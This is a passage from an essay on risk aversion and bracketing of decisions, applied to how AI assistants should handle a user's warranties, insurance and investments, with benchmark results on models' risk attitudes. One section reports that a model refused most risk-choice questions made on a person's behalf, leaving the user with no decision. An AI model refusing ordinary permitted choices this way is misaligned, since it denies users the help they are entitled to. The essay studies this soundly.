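Defenders could instead treat her as sophisticated rather than resolute, meaning that she predicts her own later choices and plans around them. She knows that on day 100 she will face one coin and refuse it. That makes day 99 effectively the last day, so she will refuse then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. She refuses all hundred coins, although she would have paid up to about $4,150 to somebody who could force her to accept them. Thoma points out that this backward reasoning fails if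 there is always a good chance of more coins to come, as there usually is in life. Defenders might also say that a person need not be strictly resolute or strictly sophisticated, but then almost any set of choices is consistent with the same r.

Stefánsson (2020) thinks the sophisticated answer is the realistic one. *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse* analyses the hundred days as a game between a person's successive selves. She can choose only for today, and each self does better by refusing its own coin while hoping the others accept theirs. Each refusal is reasonable, but together they lose her the $5,000, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma between several people. On this account Ruth's problem is that she cannot bind herself, not that she misjudges the coin. Instructing an assistant once for the whole year might give her a way to do so.

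Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that the long run does not remove as much caution as Thoma suggests. He proves that, with enough other gambles to come, a person's choices usually favour the option with the higher expected value, both under Buchak's theory and for most cautious people who maximise expected utility. But the number of gambles needed can be very large. He compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101 people. Someone whose utility is the square root of the number cured must face this choice more than 2,540 times before she prefers the gamble, and someone with logarithmic utility at least 5,060 times. For Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², he gives a figure of 11, but this seems to be a mistake. On Buchak's formula, eleven gambles are worth about 1.1 cures, against 11 for certain, and the gamble becomes the better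 option only after about 320,000 repetitions. The corrected figure strengthens his case, but his gamble is only 1% better on average, whereas Ruth's coin is so favourable that three plays are enough.

Adding many small bets also barely changes the value of a high-stakes one. With r(p) = p², dropping the policy against a $1,000,000 debt is worth −$50 to Ruth on its own. If she also plays a hundred coins, it is still worth about −$50, because losing a million dollars is far worse than any result of the coins. Thoma limited her claim to small stakes, so she and Wilkinson disagree less about Ruth than about whether a theory that matters only for large stakes is a real alternative. Wilkinson thinks it is, because those are the decisions people most need to get right.

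If Ruth counts small warranties together with the other risks in her life, most plausible attitudes to risk give her little reason to buy them, though they still support insuring her house. But this conclusion depends on accepting that she ought to count them that way. Thoma was criticizing a theory of rational choice, and she says that the colleague's preferences do not obviously involve a mistake.

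### Caution as a means and caution as an end

Ruth's reason for being cautious also matters. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish two views of a person's attitude to risk. On the instrumental view, it is a strategy for getting things she values, such as money or an on-time arrival. On the intrinsic view, she also cares about the risk itself. Exposure to it may distress her, or she may see herself as a careful person and feel alienated when somebody takes chances on her behalf, even if the result is good.

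Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a cautious client whose financial adviser secretly makes an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings. The bet could have lost everything, but it pays off, and she ends up with slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. They think that on the instrumental view he has not deprived her of anything she values, because she wanted money and got it, while on the intrinsic view he has, because she did not want anybody to take risks with her savings, however they turned out. They add that whether he wronged her is a broader question, which could also depend on whether she had agreed.

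The instrumental view can be stricter than the example suggests. On this view, we can excuse an adviser for using a different strategy only if it was a good way of getting what the client wants, judged on what he knew at the time rather than on the result. If her caution was her considered way of securing her retirement, the adviser's bet was a bad means to that end when he made it, and he was lucky. She can complain about that without caring about risk for its own sake.

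An assistant that declines Ruth's small warranties passes that test much more easily than the adviser does. If she buys warranties to keep her spending down and avoid nasty surprises, pooling the risks over a year gives her more money and very little chance of a bad total. On the intrinsic view, she could still object, because she might like knowing that the washing machine is covered, and more money would not replace that. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that an assistant may depart from its user's attitude to risk if that attitude is only a means to something else, but should follow it if the user values it for itself.

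They also describe why the two are hard to tell apart. Pat arrives at the airport three hours before a flight and Matt arrives one hour before, although they hate waiting equally and hate missing flights equally. Pat may have a more cautious strategy, or she may dislike the worry so much that arriving two hours earlier is more pleasant for her overall. Her behaviour would look the same in both cases.

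### Correcting what people choose

If Ruth's refusals are mistakes, someone still has to work out what she would choose without them. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The economist or adviser treats inconsistent choices as errors, reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on if she had reasoned properly, and uses those to judge what is good for her. For example, Ludwig and colleagues propose that an assistant should aim for the choice Ruth would make after carefully processing all the information.

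Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker worked out a version in 2001 that deals directly with loss aversion. In their example, as Infante and colleagues describe it, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who earlier gave inconsistent answers to survey questions about risky treatments. The doctor estimates a prospect theory model from those answers, removes the loss aversion and the misweighting of probabilities, and uses what is left to choose.

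This procedure would work badly for Ruth. With λ set to 1 and straight-line values, she would have no caution left. She would accept the $200 coin, but also the coin that wins $1,000,100 or loses $1,000,000, and she would drop the policy against a $1,000,000 debt, because each choice gains $50 on average. (Most patients would keep some caution, because the procedure preserves any curvature in their values.) Correcting only her narrow bracketing gives different results. If her λ stays at 2.5 and applies to the year's total, she accepts a hundred small coins and keeps the large policies. An assistant that means to correct her has to decide whether the error was her narrow bracketing or her dislike of losses, and evidence that she brackets narrowly doesn't show that her dislike of losses is a mistake.

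Bernheim and Rangel proposed a more modest method. As Infante and colleagues describe it, the method separates a person's options from the conditions under which she chooses, such as the order of dishes on a cafeteria counter. If she prefers one option to another under all conditions, the planner respects that. If her preference changes with the conditions, the planner can discard choices she made when something impaired her attention or her ability to process information. If the remaining choices still conflict, the planner accepts that there is no answer.

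The method's result for Ruth depends on whether seeing one coin at a time counts as an impairment. It seems reasonable to call seeing choices separately an impairment in the 1981 problem, where nobody chose the worse combination once the totals were visible. If an assistant discards her one-at-a-time choices as impaired, only her acceptance of the bundle remains. If it keeps them, her choices conflict, and the method doesn't settle the question of warranties.

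Infante and colleagues object to the idea that there are hidden, consistent preferences to recover, which they think pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In one of their examples, students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but it does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has perfect information, memory and self-control but is otherwise just like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to pick cream cake if it is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner might be too, since more intelligence gives him no reason to want cake more or less. It is therefore not clear that removing Joe's errors would leave one fixed preference.

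Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by treating consistency as a standard that preferences should meet, which doesn't require a rational agent hidden inside each person. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, replies to this kind of defence that even if a person ought to have consistent preferences, there may be several ways to reach them, and her present attitudes may not favour any one of them. Thoma suspects that this is often true of risk. Someone who gives the usual answers to the Allais paradox can make them consistent in a more cautious or a less cautious way, and there may be no psychological fact about which one reflects her real attitude. Thoma does not test this hypothesis. If it is true of Ruth, an assistant that claims to have found her true attitude to risk has made it up.

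Loss aversion adds further uncertainty because losses depend on a reference point. Ruth kept the $250 excess on her insurance because the move to $750 was worth −10 to her. If she had started with the $750 excess, moving to $250 would mean a 90% chance of being $100 worse off and a 10% chance of being $400 better off. That is worth −185 to her, so she would keep the $750 excess. She prefers whichever policy she already has. If her loss aversion is a bias, the high excess is better because it saves her $50 a year on average. If it is a real preference, she would dislike the switch at first, but once she was used to the new policy she would not want to go back. An assistant that judges only by how she feels about the change today would leave her paying for the low excess indefinitely.

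### Finding out which description fits Ruth

An assistant can first show Ruth what her refusals add up to over a year and ask whether she wants to change anything. Bleichrodt and his co-authors recommended something similar, an interview in which clients reconsider their inconsistent answers. If Ruth starts declining small warranties and is still declining them a month later, her earlier choices were probably mistakes. If she understands the figures and keeps buying the warranties, that is good evidence of a preference. She could also decide that she had misjudged the bundle rather than the individual choices.

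How the assistant asks will affect her answers. It should estimate her λ using balanced gains and losses, because people look more loss averse when the gains on offer are larger than the losses. Zeif and Yechiam found this, and Lejarraga and Hertwig report the same of experiments by Walasek and Stewart. The assistant should also ask her to choose between two new policies, so that she cannot stay with what she has, and should sometimes show the single choices before the totals and sometimes after. If her answers keep changing with the wording, Thoma's hypothesis may fit her best, and the assistant should ask her to settle on an attitude instead of inferring one.

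If her preference is real, more specific questions can help explain it. The assistant could ask whether she would accept a hundred small gambles if she saw every result, and whether she would accept them if she saw only the total. If she would accept them only in the second case, she wants to avoid the hurt of separate losses, and the assistant could pool the risks and report to her less often. If she would object even to a risk that turned out well and that she never heard about, she cares about the exposure itself. If her savings are usually gone before a repair bill arrives, her warranties are probably helping her save.

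Her reaction to a real loss is better evidence than any of these answers. Suppose she agrees to decline warranties, and then the washing machine needs a $400 repair. If she asks for every warranty back, she may be judging the repair alone again, so the assistant should first show her the bill next to what she saved that year by declining warranties. If she looks at both and still wants the warranties, it should buy them.

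## How an AI assistant comes to have an attitude to risk

An assistant may have to decide about Ruth's washing machine before it has asked her any of these questions. It will then rely on whatever attitude to risk its language model acquired from its developers' training, and these attitudes differ a good deal between models.

### What models choose by default

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured models' attitudes to risk with a method that economists use on people. They gave a model a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The tokens had no value outside the game. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, asked about each amount 50 times, and estimated the model's certainty equivalent as the amount at which it takes the gamble half the time. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so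 a certainty equivalent well below 10 indicates risk aversion. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5, because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens and such a model typically prefers the gamble to a sure 9 but accepts a sure 10.

Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions' certainty equivalents changed more erratically, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of risk neutrality. When Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, the newer model followed expected value more often in six.

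They think newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and simply act on it. The early GPT models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all eleven sure amounts at once or when the prompt asked them to reason before answering, both of which make the calculation easier. Older models could usually do the arithmetic too. Most models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of the answers that went against it, but the older ones more often chose based on the details of the scenario instead.

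Some models also choose differently depending on whom they are choosing for. The table gives certainty equivalents for the same gamble when the tokens went to the model itself, to a person whose preferences the model had to estimate, or to another AI.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
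| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

None of these models had any information about the person. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 treated the person as cautious enough to give up about a fifth of the gamble's average value, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated them as not cautious at all. If Ruth says nothing about her attitude to risk, how her assistant treats her depends on which company's model it runs on. However, the token gambles have no losing outcomes, so these scores don't measure loss aversion and can't be used to predict whether any of the models would accept Ruth's coin.

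Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the main exception to the drift towards neutrality. It was strongly risk averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, most of all in those about an AI's own autonomy and reach. It was also the least stable of the four models by Mikaelson and colleagues' own measure, although they describe it as "substantially more stable than the other models". The standard deviation of its certainty equivalent was 0.312 tokens, against 0.002 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.034 for Grok 4.6. Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens, and swapping the order of the two options moved it by 0.95. Neither change moved the certainty equivalents of the other three models.

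Its successor, Opus 5.5, may be even more cautious, as Mikaelson and colleagues describe it, but they could not measure its attitude to risk because it refused to answer so many of the questions. It refused 69% of the time when choosing for a person. The refusals seem to have depended on wording, since in the scenario about an AI's autonomy it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. Refusing is also different from choosing the safe option, because if Ruth's assistant refuses to decide about a warranty, she ends up without one.

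### Answers without reasoning

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, made twelve models answer with a single letter, so that they could not write out calculations first. Each model chose between two portfolios described by their expected yearly return (μ) and standard deviation (σ), both in percent. Buchanan and Foster then fitted the value μ − β(σ² + μ²) to the choices, where a higher β means more risk aversion. All twelve models were risk averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

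For example, suppose one portfolio returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. The second is better if β is below 4 ÷ 864, or about 0.0046. An assistant running on Qwen3 8B would put Ruth's savings in the riskier portfolio, and one running on Ministral 3 8B would put them in the safer one.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Most of the models in the second were older or smaller, and the first study found that early GPT models were more cautious when they answered without reasoning. The subject may also matter. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were close to neutral nearly everywhere else, were strongly cautious when the scenario involved investing a pension fund.

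Buchanan and Foster also found that the models' preferences depended on how the options were listed. Given two identical portfolios, most models strongly favoured one label, and six of the seven models with public weights leaned towards the first option. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster point out that a bias between identical portfolios does no harm, and that it shows only when a model is close to indifferent. Many of Ruth's small decisions are close, because a warranty may cost only a few dollars more than it is worth. Each mistake would cost her little, but a shop that always lists its warranty first could push them all in the same direction.

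### Where risk neutrality agrees with broad bracketing

A risk-neutral model judges each choice by itself, so strictly speaking it brackets narrowly, but over many small, independent bets it chooses almost exactly as a broad bracketer would. Suppose Ruth's λ is 2.5 and her other risks this year follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $5,000. Somebody offers her a coin flip whose outcome is a fixed sum above or below its average. The table shows the smallest average gain at which she should accept, first if she judges the flip alone and then if she judges it together with her other risks this year.

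| Coin flip | Judged alone | Counted with her year |
|---|---|---|
| $150 either side, independent of her other risks | $64 | $0.77 |
| $150 either side, correlation of 0.5 with her other risks | $64 | $26 |
| $5,000 either side, independent of her other risks | $2,143 | about $800 |

A risk-neutral assistant accepts any bet with a positive average return. In the first row it differs from the broad bracketer by 77 cents, because a small independent bet hardly changes the spread of a year that already varies by thousands of dollars. Ruth's habit of judging the coin alone differs from the broad bracketer by $63. In the second row the bet tends to lose in the same years as everything else, so risk neutrality is a noticeable mistake. In the third row the bet is as large as all her other risks combined.

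Risk neutrality fails worst on rare disasters. A risk-neutral assistant would drop the insurance policy against a $1,000,000 debt, which Ruth should keep at her λ even in a bundle of a hundred. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only gambles with even odds, and they recommend studying low probabilities of extreme outcomes next. We therefore can't tell from a model's certainty equivalent of 9.5 whether it would drop the policy or keep it.

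A good assistant would become more cautious as the stakes grew, and some models do. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models gambles with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million, each paying either half or one and a half times its average. A person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility should give up about a fortieth of a cent to avoid the smallest gamble and about 13% of the average to avoid the largest. GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched this pattern, giving up nothing at $10 and about 8% at $10 million. Over the same range, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from giving up about 5% to about 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%.

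The 5% is far too much at $10. It comes to 50 cents, which someone with logarithmic utility would give up if she had only $15 besides the gamble. The prompt did not mention anyone's wealth, so the models had no other money to consider alongside the gamble. But an assistant that knew Ruth's finances and still gave up 5% on every small risk would be bracketing narrowly, as she does.

### Do models add risks up?

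Neither study tested whether a model given several decisions for one person considers them together. Mikaelson and colleagues told the models nothing about future rounds, and Buchanan and Foster opened a separate session for every question. The closest evidence, though weak, is the student thesis in which DeepSeek agents bet less when they saw results more often.

The pension scenario asked Opus 5 to choose between a fund with a sure yearly return over the next decade and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year throughout. In one answer, it chose the sure return, explaining that the fund with the higher average would be better over many independent repetitions, but that a single draw lasting ten years offers no averaging. Samuelson's colleague reasoned in much the same way about a single coin toss. So the model can state the argument for bundling, although it treated this decision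 as the only one, as the scenario invited it to.

In another answer, with the sure return set at 5%, the same model took the gamble. It argued that even a very cautious investor, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 10, would value the gamble at about 5.9% a year. That figure is right for a gamble on one year's return, but here one draw settles all ten years, and the same investor would value the gamble at only about 2.8% a year. Narrow bracketing usually makes a good bet look too dangerous, but in this case the model made a bad bet look safe by judging a decade by the risk of a single year, when the ten years could not offset one another. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, so this error in the explanation may not have caused the choice.

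The 1981 problem would be a poor test of whether a model adds risks up. A risk-neutral model always takes the gamble worth $250 over the sure $240, so it never ends up with the dominated combination, however it brackets. A hedge like those in the Toulouse experiment would work better. Suppose the assistant knows that Ruth already stands to win or lose $100 on a coin flip, and she is offered a contract that pays the exact reverse for $1. A cautious model would buy the contract if it combined the two risks, but refuse if it considered the contract alone, as a fair $100 coin flip with a $1 fee. A risk-neutral model would also refuse, so the test can only detect broad bracketing in a model that is cautious at those stakes.

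### What a single refusal seems to prove

An assistant can replace its default attitude to risk with one learned from Ruth's choices. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers from a person's behaviour what she is trying to maximise. If the software assumes that Ruth maximises the expected utility of her wealth, it can explain her refusal of the coin bet only by extra money being worth less to her the more she has. Rabin showed in 2000 that this explanation implies implausible caution about larger bets. For example, a person who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all.

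A rougher version of his argument works for Ruth's coin. Suppose that she would refuse it at every level of wealth, and that each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before.

1. The $200 she could win is worth no more to her than the $100 she could lose. A dollar at the top of that $300 range is therefore worth at most half as much as a dollar at the bottom.
2. The same holds for every $300 range above it, so the value of a dollar halves at least every $300. All the money she could ever win is then worth at most 300 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 600 of her present dollars.
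3. Going down, the first $300 she loses costs her at least 300 present dollars, and each dollar after that counts at least double. Losing $450 therefore costs at least 300 + 2 × 150 = 600.

She must refuse any fair coin flip that could cost her more than $450, whatever the prize.

The exponential utility function fitted earlier to her coin flip implies an even stricter limit. Its coefficient a, about 0.0048 per dollar, solves e^(−200a) + e^(100a) = 2. Even an infinite prize would only reduce the first term to zero, so she refuses any coin flip whose possible loss L makes e^(aL) greater than 2, which is any loss above about $144.

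An assistant that acted on this estimate would seriously harm her. If shares return seven percentage points a year more than a safe account, with a standard deviation of 20%, the best amount to hold in shares under this function is 0.07 ÷ (0.0048 × 0.04), or about $364, whether she has $5,000 or $5 million. The assistant would also pay up to about $4,500 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing $5,000, which is an average loss of $500.

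Using a utility function under which people care less about a fixed risk as they get richer does not fix the estimate. If Ruth has $20,000, the assistant needs a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 96 to explain the refusal, and it would still put only about $364 in shares. More data does not help either, because each warranty she buys makes the assistant assign a higher probability to the wrong explanation.

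### Questions that tell the explanations apart

The software errs because it tests only one explanation. If it also allows for loss aversion, a λ just above 2 explains why Ruth refuses the coin without implying anything absurd about large prizes. It then has to estimate whether she judges the coin alone or together with other risks, since a λ of 2.5 explains the refusal only if she judges it alone. It should also allow for the possibility that she minds each loss when she sees it, whatever the total.

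All three explanations predict that she buys warranties, so the assistant cannot learn which is right by watching her buy more. It has to offer her a choice for which the explanations predict different decisions.

| Offer | Falling value of money | Loss aversion, each offer judged alone | Hurt by every loss she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of winning $1,000,000 or losing $1,000 | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
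| 100 coins as one package, only the total reported | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| 100 coins as one package, every result reported daily | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| One coin, shown as part of her year's total | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |

The first column assumes an exponential utility function with a coefficient just above 0.0048. Someone with this utility function gives the same answer however the assistant bundles the coins, so the first two offers test that explanation. The last two distinguish between the other explanations.

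Suppose the assistant initially considers the three explanations equally likely and assumes that each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being a slip. Ruth accepts the first two offers and refuses the third. The probability of those answers is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if the falling value of money explains her choices, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if she judges each offer alone, and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 if each loss hurts her. Dividing each by their sum gives about 1%, 10% and 89%. Had she accepted the third offer too, the assistant would have been about 90% sure that she judges offers alone. This calculation doesn't settle whether the assistant should defer to the attitude it has inferred.

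The columns don't cover a person who refuses an offer because refusing takes no effort. To rule that out, the assistant can require a tap for either answer, or make accepting the default in half of the questions. For the last offer, it should remind her of her other bets and also show her a chart of her possible totals.

### Why answers about lotteries mislead

The calculation assumed that slips are rare and independent, but people's answers to questions about gambles are less reliable than that. After reviewing the evidence, Clatterbuck and colleagues advise developers against fitting an assistant to a person's hypothetical choices between lotteries. They cite a 2002 experiment by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in which people were more cautious with real money than with imaginary money, and grew more cautious as the sums rose only when the money was real. In a later review,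 Holt and Laury found that which of two people appears more cautious can depend on the method used to measure caution.

Asking people directly how willing they are to take risks works better. Dohmen and colleagues surveyed about 22,000 Germans and found that the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's attitude to risk and predicted what people did in experiments with real payoffs. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest that an assistant ask for a number from 0 to 10 and assign the person to one of five broad classes. For example, someone in the most cautious class would arrive at the airport six hours before an international flight, and someone in the boldest class one hour before. The assistant would then adjust the class separately for each area of life, so that what it learned about someone's investments would not affect how it handled her health.

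This sensibly guards against overgeneralising, because people's willingness to take risks differs between areas. In the German data, answers for different areas correlated at only about 0.5. But the scheme brackets narrowly, because it labels individual actions as safe or risky and matches them to the person's class. Somebody who answered 2 would get a cautious choice about each warranty, even if what she fears is a bad year. It is also unclear from her number whether she was thinking of single choices or of her life as a whole.

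The four offers in the table are lottery questions too, so these doubts apply to them. But the explanations predict opposite answers by a wide margin, and the assistant needs only a yes or a no to each offer, not a precise coefficient, which is what such questions are worst at measuring. The assistant can also follow the advice of Clatterbuck and colleagues to make questions resemble real decisions, by asking about Ruth's own appliances and showing what repairs would cost her over a year.

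### Setting the attitude directly

Ruth could also tell the assistant to be careful. How well this works depends on how well she knows and can describe her own attitude to risk, and Clatterbuck and colleagues note that language models tend to apply instructions too broadly. "Be careful" does not specify whether she means each purchase or the year's total. The assistant may also miss weaker hints. Mikaelson and colleagues added sentences to the prompt, such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer, and most of these additions hardly changed the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6.

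Developers can also fine-tune a model, adjusting its internal weights through further training. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two attitudes, one almost risk neutral (a β of 0.0001) and one cautious (0.0045), and report that its choices then closely matched the targets. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, could in principle change its attitude to risk without retraining.

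Precision of this kind is useful only if the target is right. Fine-tuning could instill the coefficient that makes Ruth refuse a billion dollars as accurately as a sensible one. Along with an attitude to risk, training can also teach a model whether to judge risks one at a time or together. Buchanan and Foster set their target for one choice between portfolios at a time, and a model that learns caution this way may apply it to each of Ruth's decisions separately. To make it cautious about her year as a whole, a developer would have to train it on whole sets of decisions and score it on their combined outcome.

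## Whose decisions should be added together: one person's or all users'

A developer who trains an assistant on combined outcomes has to decide whose outcomes to combine. The developer could add up all the decisions the assistant makes for Ruth, or add up one kind of decision, such as whether to buy a warranty, across everyone who uses the assistant. Good bets look safe when combined either way, but while Ruth receives the total of her own decisions, nobody receives the total across users.

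Suppose an assistant accepts a million independent flips of Ruth's coin in a year, either 100 for each of 10,000 users or one for each of a million users.

| | 10,000 users, 100 flips each | 1,000,000 users, one flip each |
|---|---|---|
| Average total across all users | +$50 million | +$50 million |
| Standard deviation of that total | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Users who end the year with a loss | about 4 | about 500,000 |

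A developer who looks only at the total cannot tell the two columns apart. But a user with one flip has a 50% chance of losing money, no matter how many other people use the same assistant.

### The moral proxy problem

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks on whose behalf artificial agents decide. A moral proxy, in her sense, is an artificial agent that acts as an extension of a person or group because it cannot bear moral responsibility itself. It might represent a low-level agent, someone who would have faced the choice without the software, such as the owner of a self-driving car. It might instead represent a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who can control the choices of many artificial agents at once. Thoma calls the difficulty of deciding which of them it represents the moral proxy problem.

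Thoma uses two cases to show that the answer affects how the software should treat risk. In one, a computerised rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1 the team would certainly save one person. At Accident 2 it would have an even chance of saving three people or nobody, which is 1.5 people on average. Thoma thinks many people would choose Accident 1 even with time to reflect, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For readers who disagree, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34%, which still makes Accident 2 better on average, by 0.02 lives.

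In the other case, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in a car coming up behind. Its own passenger is safe either way. Changing lanes kills 0.002 people on average and staying kills 0.003, but Thoma expects many people to choose staying, because that rules out killing two.

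Developers usually specify a goal for an artificial agent and train it to achieve as much of that goal as possible on average. Such an agent would choose Accident 2 and change lanes. Caution about money can be justified because each extra dollar matters less than the last, but the third life saved matters as much as the first. Thoma calls caution that isn't explained by diminishing value "pure" risk aversion, and points out that the usual method rules it out without anyone having argued that it should.

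### A hundred rescues and 100,000 lane changes

Thoma then supposes that a designer has to choose one rule for 100 independent rescue calls. Always choosing Accident 1 saves 100 people. Always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and she puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5%. The actual figure is about 0.04%. On each call, Accident 2 has even odds of saving two more people than Accident 1 or one fewer, which matches Ruth's coin if each life is replaced with $100.

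She considers 100,000 independent lane-change cases, in which staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. She puts the chance of fewer than 250 deaths from staying in lane below 0.1%, but it is closer to 0.14%. She correctly puts the chance of more than 250 deaths from changing lanes at about 0.7%. A more direct comparison is the chance that changing lanes would kill more people than staying, which is about one in 10,000.

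Thoma thinks it would be unreasonable for the designer to stick with the safe option at these odds. She concludes that a proxy for a designer should be risk neutral in each choice, while a proxy for a user may need to be risk averse, or at least let the user set how cautious it is. The cautious rescue coordinator and the bold designer are different people facing different choices, so neither contradicts herself as Ruth seems to when she refuses one coin flip and accepts a hundred. In her talk *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, Thoma remarks that most coordinators will face such a choice at most once in their lives.

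The designer's near certainty depends on how good the bet is, how many cases there are, and whether the cases are independent. In the version where Accident 2 has only a 34% chance of saving three people, a designer who chose it in all of 100 calls would have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe rule. It would take about 27,000 calls to bring that chance below 1%, and a rescue service would not face that many such calls. The cases would also not be independent if all the cars' sensors shared a fault.

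Thoma grants in a footnote that a person who often faces the same kind of risky decision may have reason to be risk neutral about it even from her own point of view. Ruth's warranties are an example. She is offered so many in a year that routinely buying them would be expensive, so a proxy for Ruth and a proxy for the assistant's developer would both decline most of them. The two proxies disagree over decisions that are rare and serious for one person but routine for the developer.

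### Whose gain pays for whose loss

One such decision is whether to drop the $150 policy against a one-in-10,000 chance of owing $1,000,000. Suppose an assistant drops it for a million users. They save $150 million in premiums, and about 100 of them end up owing $1 million each. On average, the users are $50 million better off in total, and the chance that they lose money in total is roughly one in a million. By the reasoning about the rescue calls, the developer should drop everybody's policy. But every user with Ruth's λ of 2.5 would rather keep hers, and the $150 saved by each of the others does nothing for the hundred who are ruined. The developer could make the total matter to each user by collecting everybody's $150 and paying the claims out of it, but it would then be selling the same insurance.

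The rescue calls seem different, although a person who dies at Accident 1 also gets nothing from the survivors of Accident 2. Suppose that anyone might one day be a victim at either kind of accident, and nobody knows which. The bolder rule saves 150 people where the cautious rule saves 100, so it raises each person's chance of being saved by half. Each person has only two possible outcomes, being saved or not, so the higher chance is better for them whatever their attitude to risk. Everyone could therefore accept the bolder rule by looking only at their own prospects, which no user with Ruth's λ could do in the insurance case.

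So the near certainty of a better total is a poor guide by itself. Thoma says that a risk-averse low-level agent would not endorse a risk-neutral design, and this is true of her coordinator, who cares how many people each call saves. But the people the coordinator is trying to save probably would endorse it, and their view seems to matter more.

### The head of the company

Companies face a version of the same question, and there the company bears the combined gains and losses. The economist Richard Thaler says he asked about two dozen division managers from one company whether they would take on a project with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. Only three said yes, but their chief executive wanted all of the projects. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, likewise argued that organisations become too cautious when their managers judge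 each project by itself.

The chief executive was right, because the gains and losses all reach one set of accounts. Twenty-five such projects gain $12.5 million on average and have a 5.4% chance of losing money overall. The managers were reasonable too, because a manager whose project fails may lose a bonus or a job, and another division's success will not restore it. The company can fix this by judging managers on whether a bet was good when they made it, and it can pay for that out of the total gain.

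Like the chief executive, the developer of an assistant settles thousands of decisions by making one, but it doesn't own the results. If it tells a million users to take risks, it has no pool of winnings from which to compensate those who lose, and the users never agreed to share one. A developer that judges its assistant by the average gain per user is therefore making the chief executive's choice with other people's money. It would be easy to do this by accident, since an average over users is the natural thing to measure.

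Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that automation may let people make many more of their key choices, so that even cautious people might act more like risk-neutral ones. Their reasoning applies to anyone whose own number of choices goes up. But if an assistant makes the same single choice for more and more people, none of them has a new reason to take more risk.

### One patient or many

Doctors decide for one patient at a time, but in effect they set a practice for all similar patients. Redelmeier and Tversky (1990), in *Discrepancy between Medical Decisions for Individual Patients and for Groups*, described the same cases to doctors either as one patient or as a group of similar patients. Doctors considering one patient were more likely to order an additional test and gave more weight to that patient's personal concerns. Doctors considering the group gave more weight to how effective a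 measure was in general.

A wider bracket should not change the answer if only each patient's health is at stake, because the test is as likely to help each patient whether the doctor pictures one or a hundred. A wider bracket can reasonably change the answer if the patients share something, such as a budget or the doctor's time. Money spent on one patient's test can't pay for another's treatment, so the costs add up across patients even though the health benefits do not.

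DeKay and Kim (2005), in *When Things Don't Add Up*, found that people were more willing to accept a good gamble repeated many times when they felt that the outcomes were fungible, meaning that a gain in one would make up for a loss in another. Repetition had much less effect when they felt that the outcomes were not fungible, as with treatments for different patients. People may therefore have a sound reason to resist going from adding up one user's decisions to adding up all users' decisions, and a developer should not expect to change their minds with a chart of the total.

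### Arguments for the user and for the designer

Thoma does not decide between the two perspectives. In an essay for general readers, she calls the choice hard and suggests that the answer may vary between uses of the technology.

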